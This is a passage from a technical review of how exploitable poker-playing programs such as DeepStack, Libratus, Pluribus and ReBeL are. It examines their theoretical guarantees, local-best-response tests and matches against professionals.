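In the proof, $j$ is the number of situations at which the lookahead can stop, and $k=\Delta N\sqrt A$. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and worst possible results, $N$ is the number of decision points in the lookahead, and $A$ is the number of actions available at each.

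Rough figures for hold'em show how little this guarantees. A player can win or lose 200 big blinds, so $\Delta$ is 400. With $N=10^7$, $A=5$ and $T=1{,}000$, the solver's contribution from a single step is

$$\frac{400\times10^7\times\sqrt5}{\sqrt{1{,}000}}\approx 2.8\times10^8$$

big blinds per hand. Nobody can lose more than 200. The solver would need about 2 × 10^15 iterations to bring this term down even to that level.

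Bounds of this type are usually very loose. The corresponding figure for Cepheus would be even larger, because its game had over a million times as many decision points, yet Cepheus's measured exploitability was below 1 mbb/h. The theorem's huge figure for DeepStack is therefore not evidence of whether DeepStack plays well or badly.

The network's error is a separate problem, because nobody knows $\delta$. The researchers measured the average loss on random situations not seen in training, with values expressed as fractions of the pot. It was 0.026 for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network. The theorem requires a limit on the worst error, which an average doesn't provide. The loss function also squares small errors, so 0.034 doesn't mean that the values were typically off by 3.4% of the pot. However, some of the measured loss may not be real error, because a situation can have several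 equilibria with different values.

*Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) warns that wrong predictions could produce a highly exploitable strategy, and names the way the networks encode ranges as one possible cause. Schmid tested the effect of inaccurate values in Leduc hold'em by replacing the network with CFR stopped after 10, 20 or 40 iterations. Longer searches lowered exploitability only to a limit set by the quality of the values, and better values lowered that limit. Nobody has measured this limit in no-limit hold'em.

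The program that played poker also departed from the conditions of the theorem in several ways:

- It considered only a few bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues state that this voids the guarantee. If a bet outside the lookahead is worth more to the opponent than any bet inside it, the stored values are too low, and no strategy may be able to hold the opponent to them.
- It stored the values the opponent earned while the solver played against itself. The theorem assumes the higher values that a best response would earn. In tests on smaller games, the self-play values generally gave less exploitable strategies, but there is no proof that they always do.
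- When DeepStack was first to act in a betting round, it used an estimate of the opponent's range to save time. In 90% of cases, the solver dealt the opponent a hand from that estimate and made them play on. If the estimate is wrong, this gives up the protection of the gadget.

The theorem supports the general method if the values are accurate, the method runs for enough iterations and it considers every legal action. The researchers had to test DeepStack itself to learn anything about its exploitability.

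### Local best response loses on every menu

DeepStack computes its strategy during play, but it always gives the same action probabilities in the same situation. Its strategy is therefore fixed, and local best response (LBR) can query it in the usual way.

The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals, next to the 2016 results for Slumbot. In the last three rows, LBR called every bet until the round in which it could start choosing its actions.

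| LBR's options | Against DeepStack | Against Slumbot 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | −428 ± 87 | 522 ± 50 |
| Fcpa on the turn and river | −383 ± 219 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| 56 bets on the turn and river | −775 ± 255 | 3,763 ± 104 |
| 56 bets on the flop, then fold or call | −602 ± 214 | 1,227 ± 79 |

All four intervals against DeepStack are entirely below zero, so bad luck doesn't explain LBR's losses. Changing DeepStack's bet sizes made little difference. Over 10,000 hands in which LBR used the fcpa menu on the turn and river, it lost 479 ± 216 when DeepStack was also limited to fcpa, and 406 ± 218 when DeepStack had slightly more actions than usual.

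These results are good evidence that DeepStack lacks the faults that LBR exposed in the competition bots. LBR had beaten all of those bots even without betting, but it lost to DeepStack that way. Unfamiliar bet sizes, which had beaten the bot that kept every hand separate, didn't help LBR either.

*DeepStack* lists the program's exploitability as 0 in its main results table, with a note that local best response (LBR) could not find a positive lower bound. Exploitability can't be negative, so the 0 is only the trivial lower bound, not an estimate of how well DeepStack plays. The LBR results are therefore not evidence that DeepStack's exploitability is low.

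When local best response (LBR) could only fold or call, it lost almost the same amount to DeepStack as to the bot that kept every hand separate. When it could choose among 56 bet sizes, it beat that bot easily but did not beat DeepStack. Some other test might still find a large weakness in DeepStack.

DeepStack's faults are most likely to appear on the flop, where it relies most on its networks. Moravčík and colleagues designed the test in the last row of the table to look for them there. However, LBR could bet only on the flop in that test, and it chose those bets as if nobody would bet again. If the network misjudges a situation, an opponent may need to bet on the turn and river as well to profit from the mistake. The researchers write that the results don't prove DeepStack flawless, and that finding its faults would take a more sophisticated search than LBR's.

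Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) reconstructed DeepStack in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* and got similar results against LBR. They followed the published description closely, but replaced DeepStack's river buckets with another network because the DeepStack paper had not described those buckets in detail. Their turn and flop networks had lower losses on unseen situations than the originals. When limited to folding and calling, LBR lost 536 ± 68 mbb/h (± one standard error) to the reconstruction.

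The reconstruction then played 150,000 hands against a later version of Slumbot, which doesn't search during play, and lost by 63 ± 40 mbb/h. Zarick and colleagues call this a considerable margin, but the loss is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the two programs may have been equally strong. The reconstruction did not beat Slumbot, even though it had succeeded against LBR and Slumbot's 2016 version had lost heavily to LBR.

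### The match against professionals

DeepStack played its match against humans between 7 November and 12 December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 players from 17 countries, all of whom described themselves as professionals when they registered. The researchers asked each player to play 3,000 hands over four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the three with the best luck-adjusted results among those who finished.

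DeepStack won by 492 ± 220 mbb/h over 44,852 hands. After AIVAT removed much of the luck, the estimate was 486 ± 40 mbb/h. The win was statistically clear and nearly ten times the 50 mbb/h that professionals aim for.

Only 11 of the 33 players finished their 3,000 hands, one of them after the four-week deadline. After adjustment for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all 11, and its lead was statistically significant against 10. The exception, Martin Sturc, took first prize with an estimated loss of 70 ± 119 mbb/h. Before the adjustment, he was ahead of DeepStack by 515 mbb/h.

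The individual results vary a great deal, as the following averages of the luck-adjusted figures show.

| Players | Number | Hands | DeepStack's winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, five smallest losses | 5 | 15,000 | 142 |
| Finished, the others | 6 | 18,000 | 604 |
| Stopped early | 22 | 11,852 | 742 |
| All | 33 | 44,852 | 486 |

Choosing the five best results afterwards makes those players look somewhat better than they were, because some of the remaining luck will have favoured them. Even so, much of DeepStack's margin came from players who did very badly. Those who stopped early lost about as much as if they had folded every hand, and three players, two of whom finished, lost significantly more than that.

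The incentives may have contributed, because there were only three prizes and a player clearly out of contention had little financial reason to concentrate or continue. Players could also have up to four games open at once, although few used more than two. Fifteen played fewer than 500 hands.

Zarick and colleagues checked their reconstruction against the published hands and found that many of the humans had played far from sound strategy by the standards of professionals and poker programs. This made it hard to compare the reconstruction with DeepStack in any situation where the opponent had already acted, so they compared only DeepStack's opening decisions.

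One of the players who stopped early, the Irish professional Dara O'Kearney, told The Independent that DeepStack felt like a human who was "a bit better than me, but not massively better". DeepStack won an estimated 78 ± 250 mbb/h over his 456 hands, which is consistent with his impression, but also with a much larger gap in skill or no gap at all.

None of these players had access to DeepStack's strategy or more than 3,000 hands in which to look for a weakness, so their losses put no upper limit on what a best response could win from it. A few weeks later, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in heads-up no-limit. Murray Campbell, who had worked on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, said in Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* that it wasn't clear which program was better, because Libratus had faced more elite professionals but DeepStack had won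 by larger margins.

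## Libratus and Pluribus: what was measured and what was not, 2017 to 2019

Libratus came from the Carnegie Mellon group that had built Claudico and Baby Tartanian8. Its makers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, calculated exactly how exploitable its main technique was in small versions of hold'em, but they tested Libratus in the full game only by playing matches. They also tested Pluribus, their six-player program of 2019, only by playing matches, although it isn't clear what exploitability should mean with six players.

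### A stored strategy for the first two rounds

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes three parts of Libratus: a strategy computed in advance, a solver that runs during play, and a program that repairs that strategy overnight.

The stored strategy, or blueprint, was computed by running a form of CFR on an abstraction. The abstraction keeps all strategically different hands separate before the flop and on the flop. On the turn it sorts 55 million different hands into 2.5 million buckets, and on the river it sorts 2.4 billion hands into 1.25 million buckets. Tartanian7, three years earlier, had 30,000 buckets in each of these rounds.

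Hands in the same bucket share a strategy, and during training each hand shifts that strategy towards what works best for that hand. Brown and Sandholm made the solver skip most of the actions that had done very badly so far, which tripled its speed. This also reduced the influence of hands that a good player would have folded earlier, so the shared strategy suited the remaining hands better.

Libratus normally plays from the blueprint only in the first two rounds, and uses the turn and river parts only to estimate what each hand is worth. It still has to translate off-tree bets in the first two rounds, but it has enough bet sizes there to keep the gaps between them small. Brown and colleagues explain that Libratus didn't search earlier because its solver always worked through to the end of the hand, which required too much computation with so much betting still to come.

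### Solving again after every bet

From the turn onwards, Libratus solves the rest of the hand, treating every private hand separately, and solves it again each time the opponent bets. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. As in DeepStack, the subgame being solved lets the opponent take a fixed value for each private hand instead of playing on. When the opponent makes a bet outside the abstraction, that value is what the opponent could have earned from the best bet in the abstraction.

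Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, changed how the solver sets these payments. Earlier methods used the most that the opponent could win with each hand against the blueprint. This guarantees that re-solving doesn't raise exploitability, but the solver may then settle for a strategy no better than the blueprint. Libratus instead uses an estimate of what each hand would be worth if both players played well. For one version of the method, Brown and Sandholm prove that

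$$\varepsilon(\sigma')\le\varepsilon(\sigma^*)+2\Delta$$

Here $\sigma'$ is the strategy after re-solving, and $\sigma^*$ is the least exploitable strategy reachable by changing only the re-solved parts of the game. $\Delta$ is the largest error in the estimated value of any hand. If no estimate is off by more than 20 mbb/h, $\sigma'$ is at most 40 mbb/h more exploitable than $\sigma^*$.

Even a poor strategy can give a good estimate of value. In a two-round version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm found that the second player should win about 37 mbb/h. An abstraction with 0.02% of the game's size produced strategies that an opponent could beat by 112 mbb/h in one seat and 21 in the other, yet the resulting estimate of the second player's winnings was 35 mbb/h. This is encouraging, but the estimate is an average over all hands, while $\Delta$ is the worst error for any single hand. Nobody can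 calculate $\Delta$ in the full game, because that would require a best response.

Brown and Sandholm also wanted the solver to waste less effort on hands that the opponent shouldn't hold. They illustrate the problem using a coin that only player 1 can see. Player 1 can sell the coin, gaining \$0.50 if it shows heads and losing \$0.50 if it shows tails. Otherwise player 2 guesses which side it shows, and player 1 wins \$1 if the guess is wrong and loses \$1 if it is right. Player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. Player 1 then expects the same amount from the guess as from selling, whichever side the coin shows, and breaks even on average.

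Suppose instead that player 2's blueprint makes facing the guess worth \$0 with heads and \$0.50 with tails. Player 1 sells heads, keeps tails and wins \$0.50 on average. A solver that lowers both values equally, as far as it can, guesses heads 5/8 of the time. The values fall to −\$0.25 and \$0.25, and player 1's average falls to (0.50 + 0.25) / 2 = \$0.375. But lowering the value of heads gains player 2 nothing, since player 1 sells heads anyway. The improved method first adds \$0.50 to the heads payment, the amount player 1 would give up by not selling. The solver then guesses heads half the time, and player 1's average falls to \$0.25.

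An opponent who reaches the turn with a seven and a two of different suits has usually made a mistake by not folding earlier, so Libratus can let that hand do slightly better on the turn and defend more strongly against more likely hands.

When a hand first reached the turn, Libratus used unsafe re-solving, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm chose this because it often works well and needs less precomputed information, but the theorem therefore doesn't cover Libratus as it played. Libratus also randomly scaled all its bet sizes up or down by up to 8% in each hand, which forced opponents to keep adapting.

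### Overnight repairs

The third part of Libratus dealt with bets before the flop, where the program still relied on translation. After each day of the match against professionals, it picked three of the humans' bet sizes, based on how often they had been used and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It tried to compute replies to them overnight, and by morning it added the replies that had converged well enough.

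In some of these calculations, the solver assumed that the opponent could also choose an ordinary bet size, and in others that the opponent had only the new size. The second assumption is riskier, because an opponent might use the new size only with strong hands, while Libratus would reply as if they used it with every hand they wanted to bet. Libratus therefore used replies based on the second assumption only when the opponent chose that size most of the time.

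The repairs make Libratus's exploitability harder to define, because the professionals faced a slightly different strategy each day. A best response to the first day's strategy might have won less against the last day's.

### Exact figures from smaller games

Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of re-solving in versions of hold'em that end after the flop or turn betting. They allowed only a few bet sizes, so the largest complete strategy took up 35 gigabytes and they could compute exploitability exactly.

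In their first experiment, on card abstraction, they solved each game with hands grouped into buckets on the last round, then re-solved that round with every hand separate. The table shows the exploitability of four approaches in mbb/h. The older safe method is the 2014 gadget, and the newer one combines estimated values, the allowance for earlier mistakes and an adjustment for uncertainty in the estimates.

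| Approach | Two rounds, 200 buckets | Two rounds, 2,000 buckets | Two rounds, 30,000 buckets | Three rounds, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-solving | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Older safe method | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Newer safe method | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The newer safe method reduced exploitability by at least three quarters in every column. Unsafe re-solving did almost as well in three of them, and slightly better in one. In the other, it made a fairly good strategy almost ten times more exploitable. The three-round game most closely resembles what Libratus did on the turn, and unsafe re-solving did little harm there. But the method gave no sign of the bad case, and Brown and Sandholm could see it only because they had the exact exploitability figures.

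The second experiment compared translation with nested solving. The game had two rounds, no card abstraction, and bets of half, three quarters and all of the pot. One player's stored strategy lacked the three-quarter bet. When the opponent made that bet, the player either translated it with the randomised pseudo-harmonic rule or solved the rest of the game again.

With translation, the player's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/h. Nested solving reduced it to between 119.1 and 150.2 mbb/h, depending on the version. The safe method with the allowance for earlier mistakes reduced it most, by a factor of twelve, but even the unsafe version reduced it to 148.3 mbb/h.

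In either seat, a best response could win more from the player using translation than from one who folded every hand. This was true even though the player had entries for the bet sizes on either side of the missing one and used the best translation rule known.

### Why these figures do not carry over

The best response in these experiments could use only the few bets the small game allowed. In the translation experiment, the opponent had just one unfamiliar bet size, which was close to two familiar ones. An opponent of Libratus could bet any whole number of chips and combine unusual bets over four rounds.

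The small games also gave the solver better information than Libratus had. In the translation experiment, neither player's strategy merged any hands, and Brown and Sandholm expected the estimated values to be quite accurate. Libratus took its estimates from a blueprint that grouped hands into buckets, with an average of about 22 different hands per bucket on the turn and about 1,900 on the river. It also translated bets in the first two rounds, whereas the player in the experiment could solve to the end of the game after any unfamiliar bet.

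Exploitability varied even among the small games. With the finest abstraction tested in each, the newer safe method was exploitable for 2.3 mbb/h in a small two-round game, 9.8 in the larger two-round game and 72.6 in the three-round game. The abstractions also differed, so these figures can't be used to estimate exploitability in a four-round game with unrestricted betting. They do support the narrower conclusion that nested solving is much harder to exploit than translation when there is time to run it.

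### The 2017 match and the missing test

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in heads-up no-limit. Kim and Les had played Claudico two years earlier. Each player was guaranteed \$20,000, and the four split another \$120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer among them.

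Libratus won by 147 mbb/h, or about 1.76 million chips, and finished ahead of all four players. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, treating the hands as independent. That implies a 95% margin of error of about 80 mbb/h, so the win itself is more certain than its size. Like DeepStack's win, this one put no upper limit on the program's exploitability.

The other full-game tests were matches against Baby Tartanian8. The table shows Libratus's winnings in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals.

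| Version of Libratus | Winnings |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with unlikely actions removed on the turn and river | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, with only bets in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction | 59 ± 28 |
| Nested solving, with the bets used against the humans | 63 ± 28 |

Without search, Libratus was about as strong as Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 champion, so most of its advantage came from nested solving. Unfamiliar bets, which Baby Tartanian8 had to translate, added only about 4 mbb/h, well within the margin of error. Libratus played for general strength rather than to exploit translation, and the small-game experiment suggests that a player looking for such weaknesses might have won far more.

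The *Science* article on Libratus reports no best-response test in the full game and doesn't refer to one in its supplement. Brown and Sandholm don't explain why. Local best response (LBR) was available, because Lisý and Bowling had posted their paper on it by January 2017, and Brown and Sandholm submitted the *Science* article that June.

Computing requirements may be part of the reason. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017), Libratus used the centre's Bridges supercomputer to play as well as to compute its strategy. A test with 56 bet sizes could have multiplied the computing needed for each hand by more than 50. But the simplest form of LBR, which only folds or calls, needs little beyond Libratus's range after each action, and the solver already calculates a strategy for every possible hand. A test of 100,000 hands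 should therefore have taken about as much computing as the match. This version of LBR had won at least 390 mbb/h from each of the four competition bots, so even a negative result against Libratus would have been informative.

Outsiders couldn't run LBR themselves because it needs the probabilities with which the actual program chooses its actions. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for the main components but withheld the code because people play heads-up no-limit for money. They licensed the technology exclusively to Strategic Machine, a company in which they had an ownership interest. After the Pluribus matches, Brown said, "We’re going to close the books on poker now", according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

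Libratus and DeepStack are hard to compare because they were tested differently. Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack was never shown to beat earlier leading programs, as Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8. But DeepStack had been tested with LBR, and Libratus had not. If someone got access to Libratus, the flop would be a good place to look for weaknesses, because the program still translated bets there and couldn't repair its replies to them overnight.

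### How Pluribus searches

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm computed its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated rental cost of \$144 (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). The blueprint is much coarser than Libratus's, with only 200 buckets in each round after the first. Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint before the flop, then searches in every later round.

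When several opponents are still in the hand, solving to the end takes too long, so the search sometimes has to stop early and estimate the value of the remaining play. A single fixed value for each stopping point doesn't work. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a player values each move by assuming that the opponent will play the equilibrium, every move is worth zero. Always playing rock then looks as good as any other strategy, even though an opponent could switch to paper and win every round.

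DeepStack avoids this problem with a neural network that takes both players' ranges into account. Pluribus instead lets every remaining player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand when the search stops. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. To make the folding version, Pluribus multiplies each probability of folding by five and rescales the rest. If the blueprint folds 25% of the time, calls 50% and raises 25%, the folding version folds 62.5%, calls 25% and raises 12.5%. The simulated opponents can respond to an unbalanced strategy with whichever of the four does best against it, but they are limited to these four and mixtures of them, while a real opponent has many more.

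The search also needs the opponents' ranges, which Pluribus works out by assuming that they have played each possible hand as it would have. This makes its re-solving unsafe. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, acknowledge that it can produce highly exploitable strategies, even with two players. They prefer this method because it usually wins more in matches and is about four times faster in six-player poker, where most hands have already been folded. To reduce the risk, Pluribus solves again from the start of the betting round rather than from its latest decision, so the opponents in the calculation can change anything they did earlier in the round.

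In support of this, they cite their 2017 experiments, which found that unsafe re-solving typically has low exploitability when it starts just after new public cards are dealt. That is a fair summary of most of the results, but re-solving also started just after the flop in the case where it raised exploitability to 396.8 mbb/h.

Pluribus plays the strategy from the solver's last iteration instead of the average over iterations, which helps it avoid bad actions that the average hasn't completely eliminated. Brown and Sandholm accept that this could make it more exploitable, but argue that its play is too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice. They report no best-response test to support this.

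### Pluribus against professionals

Pluribus played in two formats in 2019. In one, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won at least \$1 million at poker. The professionals earned between \$0.40 and \$1.60 a hand, depending on their results. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who was in which seat, so they couldn't work together against the human.

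The table shows Pluribus's winnings after AIVAT had removed much of the luck. The p-values are one-sided.

| Opponents | Hands | Winnings (mbb/h) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |

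Brown and Sandholm call 48 mbb/h a very high win rate against players of this standard. The evidence is weaker than in the Libratus match, though. In the first format, a two-sided 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/h. The humans played 13 more hands than planned, which Brown and Sandholm left out of the average. Including them would have raised it from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/h.

Brown and Sandholm suggest that Pluribus's steady results over the 12 days show that the humans couldn't find weaknesses to exploit. The professionals could follow each opponent's habits from day to day, and Pluribus's identity was not hidden. But the match was short for testing whether they could learn to exploit it. The standard error was 25 mbb/h over all 10,000 hands, so the humans' play could easily have improved gradually by a few dozen mbb/h without anyone noticing. The busiest professional played only 9,121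 hands.

### Exploitability with more than two players

An equilibrium strategy protects a player from losing on average only in a two-player game. With more players, it helps only while the others play their strategies from the same equilibrium.

In a game with three players, a player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose on average. For example, each player shows heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays them one point each; if all three match, nobody pays. When everyone chooses at random, each player breaks even on average and nobody can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point a round.

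No other strategy guarantees a better result. If a player favours heads, both opponents can always show tails, and if the player favours tails, both can always show heads. The best result anyone can guarantee is therefore a loss of one point a round, even though the random equilibrium is worth zero. If we measured exploitability from zero, even the safest strategy would have an exploitability of one point.

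The game also has several equilibria, including everyone showing heads and everyone showing tails. If two players follow one of these and the third follows the other, the third loses two points every round despite playing an equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm make the same point with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose places on a ring and try to stay far apart. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who each choose a different one are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

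Poker's rules forbid players from colluding against an opponent, and Brown and Sandholm told the professionals not to do so. But two players can hurt a third through their strategies without intending to cooperate, as in the example of the two who always show heads. Brown and Sandholm therefore set out to build a program that consistently beat strong humans, rather than one that played an equilibrium or met any other theoretical standard.

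The amount one player could win against five copies of Pluribus would still be a meaningful measure. Six copies that rotate seats must each break even on average, so if a tester replaces one of them, the tester's average winnings are a lower bound on how much a single player can gain by departing from Pluribus's strategy. If no tester could win on average, six copies would form an equilibrium. The human testers Elias and Ferguson lost their matches of this kind, so the results give no lower bound above zero.

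A program such as LBR could take their place, although it would have to track five ranges at once. Pluribus averages about 20 seconds a hand against copies of itself, on a single machine with 28 processor cores. At that rate, 50,000 hands would take about 12 days if the tester only folded or called, so the computation required is a weaker reason for not running the test than it was for Libratus.

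Researchers could let several testers plan together and measure how much the group wins. That would show how well Pluribus withstands collusion, but a high figure might reflect the advantage of playing as a team more than any fault in the program. They could also study the two-player contest that remains when everyone else has folded. On the river, a tester could calculate an exact best response from the players' ranges, as Schmid and his collaborators did when they studied re-solving with Nyx.

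Neither the Pluribus article nor its supplement reports any of these measurements. Brown and Sandholm published the hands and pseudocode but withheld the program's code for the same commercial reason as before.

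## Later search agents and their reported exploitability, 2018 to 2026

### Modicum

Pluribus ends a search by letting players choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. This method came from Modicum, a two-player program from 2018 that Brown and colleagues built to show that a strong program didn't need a supercomputer. They computed its blueprint in 700 core hours, compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8, and Modicum played a hand in about 20 seconds on a four-core processor.

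Modicum searches from the first decision of the hand and uses its blueprint only to estimate values. Before the flop and on the flop, it solves to the end of the betting round, where the opponent chooses how to play the rest of the hand. The opponent has four options on the flop, as in Pluribus, and ten before the flop. To produce the ten, Brown and colleagues first solved the opening round with the blueprint as the opponent's only option. They then repeatedly computed an approximate best response to the latest solution, added it to the options and solved the round again.

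The opponent makes this choice separately in each situation where the search stops, so ten options in 100 situations allow 10^100 combinations. Brown and colleagues prove that the search would find part of an equilibrium of the full game if the opponent could choose any strategy and the values came from an equilibrium. Modicum does not meet these conditions because it gives the opponent only a few options and uses a rough blueprint.

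Their experiment used an unfamiliar three-quarter-pot bet, in the small game that ends after the flop betting, to measure how the opponent's number of options affected exploitability. Searching was worse than translation when the opponent had one option, but with 16 it was nearly as good as having solved for the bet in advance. Searching to the end of the full game would have meant solving a game about 10,000 times larger.

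On this basis, Brown and colleagues call Modicum "likely far less exploitable" than Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot. That is plausible, because those programs translate unfamiliar bets and Modicum doesn't. But the experiment covered only one unfamiliar bet, and it used safe re-solving once the flop cards were out, whereas Modicum used unsafe re-solving throughout the first two rounds and when it first reached the turn. They did not test Modicum with local best response (LBR).

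In matches, Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 mbb/h and Slumbot by 11 ± 9 mbb/h. A version that gave the opponent only one option lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 8 mbb/h and to Slumbot by 1 ± 15 mbb/h. Brown and colleagues tried to avoid bet sizes that these two agents would have to translate, so translation errors probably explain little of Modicum's narrow wins.

### ReBeL

DeepStack's value networks learned from randomly generated situations. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) compare this to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. Their program, ReBeL, learns from situations that arise when it plays against itself.

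Chess and Go programs already learned this way, but in those games the whole position is visible. Brown and colleagues explain how to adapt the method with a simple card game. Each of two players is dealt one of 52 cards, which only a referee sees. On each turn, the player announces the probability that they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can then update both players' ranges by Bayes' rule. A position in this game consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each of the 52 cards each player might hold, and both players know all of it. The game is strategically the same as the ordinary one if the players know each other's strategies.

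ReBeL treats hold'em in the same way, with 1,326 probabilities for each player. During training, it uses CFR to solve from the current position to the end of the betting round, and its value network estimates what the rest of the hand is worth. It adds the value it computed for each pair of hole cards to the network's training data. Then it moves to one of the positions where the search stopped and repeats the process until the hand is over. It takes the ranges for the new position from a random iteration of CFR, because the network has to be accurate for the ranges that arise during solving as well as the final ones. One player also acts at random a quarter of the time, so that the training data includes unusual situations.

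The researchers generated the data on 90 machines with eight graphics processors each. Unlike DeepStack, ReBeL doesn't sort hands into buckets. Its makers chose the few bet sizes it considers, but when an opponent bets a different amount, ReBeL adds that bet to the game it is solving.

ReBeL also makes its search safe in an unusual way. A version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double shows how search can be unsafe. At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. If player 1 chooses secretly and player 2 then searches for a reply, CFR might estimate that player 1 chose rock with probability 40.01%, paper with 39.99% and scissors with 20%. The best reply to that estimate is always paper, so a player 1 who anticipates the calculation can choose scissors and win two points every round.

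DeepStack would guard against this with a gadget, which limits what the opponent can win. ReBeL instead picks one iteration of CFR at random and assumes that both players follow their strategies from that iteration. It may then always play rock in that round. But the strategies average out to an equilibrium over all the iterations, so an opponent who doesn't know which iteration ReBeL picked gains nothing. If the network's error is at most $\delta$ and the solver runs for $T$ iterations, exploitability is provably at most $C_1\delta+C_2/\sqrt T$ for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. As with DeepStack's theorem, nobody knows $\delta$ for the full game.

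Schmid objects that this argument requires the search to work the same way during play as it did in training. An agent that relies on the argument can't safely use extra time to search for longer or look further ahead, whereas DeepStack's method needs only accurate values.

The version of ReBeL that played poker also used a variant of CFR that its makers have not proved sound. They trained a second agent with a proven variant and otherwise identical settings. It did almost as well against Slumbot, winning 39 ± 6 mbb/h (± one standard error) compared with 45 ± 5. But it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3 mbb/h, whereas the first agent won by 9 ± 4.

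Brown and colleagues measured ReBeL's exploitability exactly in a game where both players automatically check or call until the turn. The game has about 2 × 10^11 decision points, even with at most three raise sizes. They trained ReBeL on many boards and stack sizes, then tested it with one stack size and one set of four public cards. ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on that whole game. They note that top poker programs typically use 100 to 1,000 iterations. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful.

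This result is good evidence that ReBeL's training works, but the test game leaves out the rounds where values are hardest for the network to learn. In the full game, the network learns values at six successive stages of a hand, each from its own estimates for the next, so errors can build up. The test game includes only the last two stages.

In the full game, LBR lost 881 ± 94 mbb/h to ReBeL (± one standard error). LBR had to call in the first two rounds, and could then fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. ReBeL also beat Dong Kim, one of the professionals who had played Libratus, by 165 ± 69 mbb/h over 7,500 hands. Its developers withheld the poker code, partly because people could use it to cheat, so outsiders can't run a stronger test on it.

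### Supremus and Student of Games

Zarick and colleagues, whose reconstruction of DeepStack had lost to Slumbot, built a stronger program, Supremus, on the same basic design. They kept continual re-solving, the 1,000 hand buckets and the seven-layer networks, but they developed a variant of CFR that converged faster, ran it for more iterations on a graphics processor, and trained the networks on far more data.

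On the turn, DeepStack solved to the end of the hand, which was only feasible with very few bet sizes. Supremus instead stops at the end of the turn betting and uses another network to estimate the value of the river, so it can consider more bet sizes.

Zarick and colleagues report that Supremus beat Slumbot by an extremely large margin and did far better than DeepStack against LBR, which they describe as "a lower exploitability than DeepStack against a local best response". But LBR had lost to DeepStack and lost by more to Supremus, so it measured no exploitability in either program. The Slumbot result is better evidence that their changes made the program stronger. Doug Polk, one of the professionals who played Claudico, later used Supremus to prepare for a match against Daniel Negreanu, which he won by about $1.2 million, according to Schmid.

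Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, built another reconstruction of DeepStack, which beat Slumbot by 103 mbb/h over 100,000 hands. In a separate comparison, it won 93 mbb/h with 1,000 iterations of CFR per decision and lost 224 mbb/h with 500. Two programs built from the same published description can therefore differ greatly in strength depending on how much computation they use, and an LBR result for one may not hold for the other.

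In 2021, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues introduced Player of Games, an algorithm they later renamed Student of Games. It plays chess, Go, the board game Scotland Yard and no-limit hold'em. Its search starts with a small tree and, while running CFR, adds the lines of play that look most promising, as Go programs do. Like ReBeL, it learns through self-play.

*Student of Games* (2021) reports that its program beat the strongest openly available no-limit agent, and proves that the program approaches perfect play as computing time and network capacity increase. The proof supports the algorithm's design but doesn't establish how exploitable the program was with the network and computing time it actually had.

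### Comparing the LBR results

The table gives LBR's winnings, so a negative number means LBR lost. The margins are 95% intervals, and those for ReBeL and the reconstructed DeepStack are therefore about twice as wide as the standard errors in the original papers.

| Agent | LBR's options | LBR's winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Fold or call in every round | −428 ± 87 |
| DeepStack, reconstructed by Zarick and colleagues | Fold or call in every round | −536 ± 133 |
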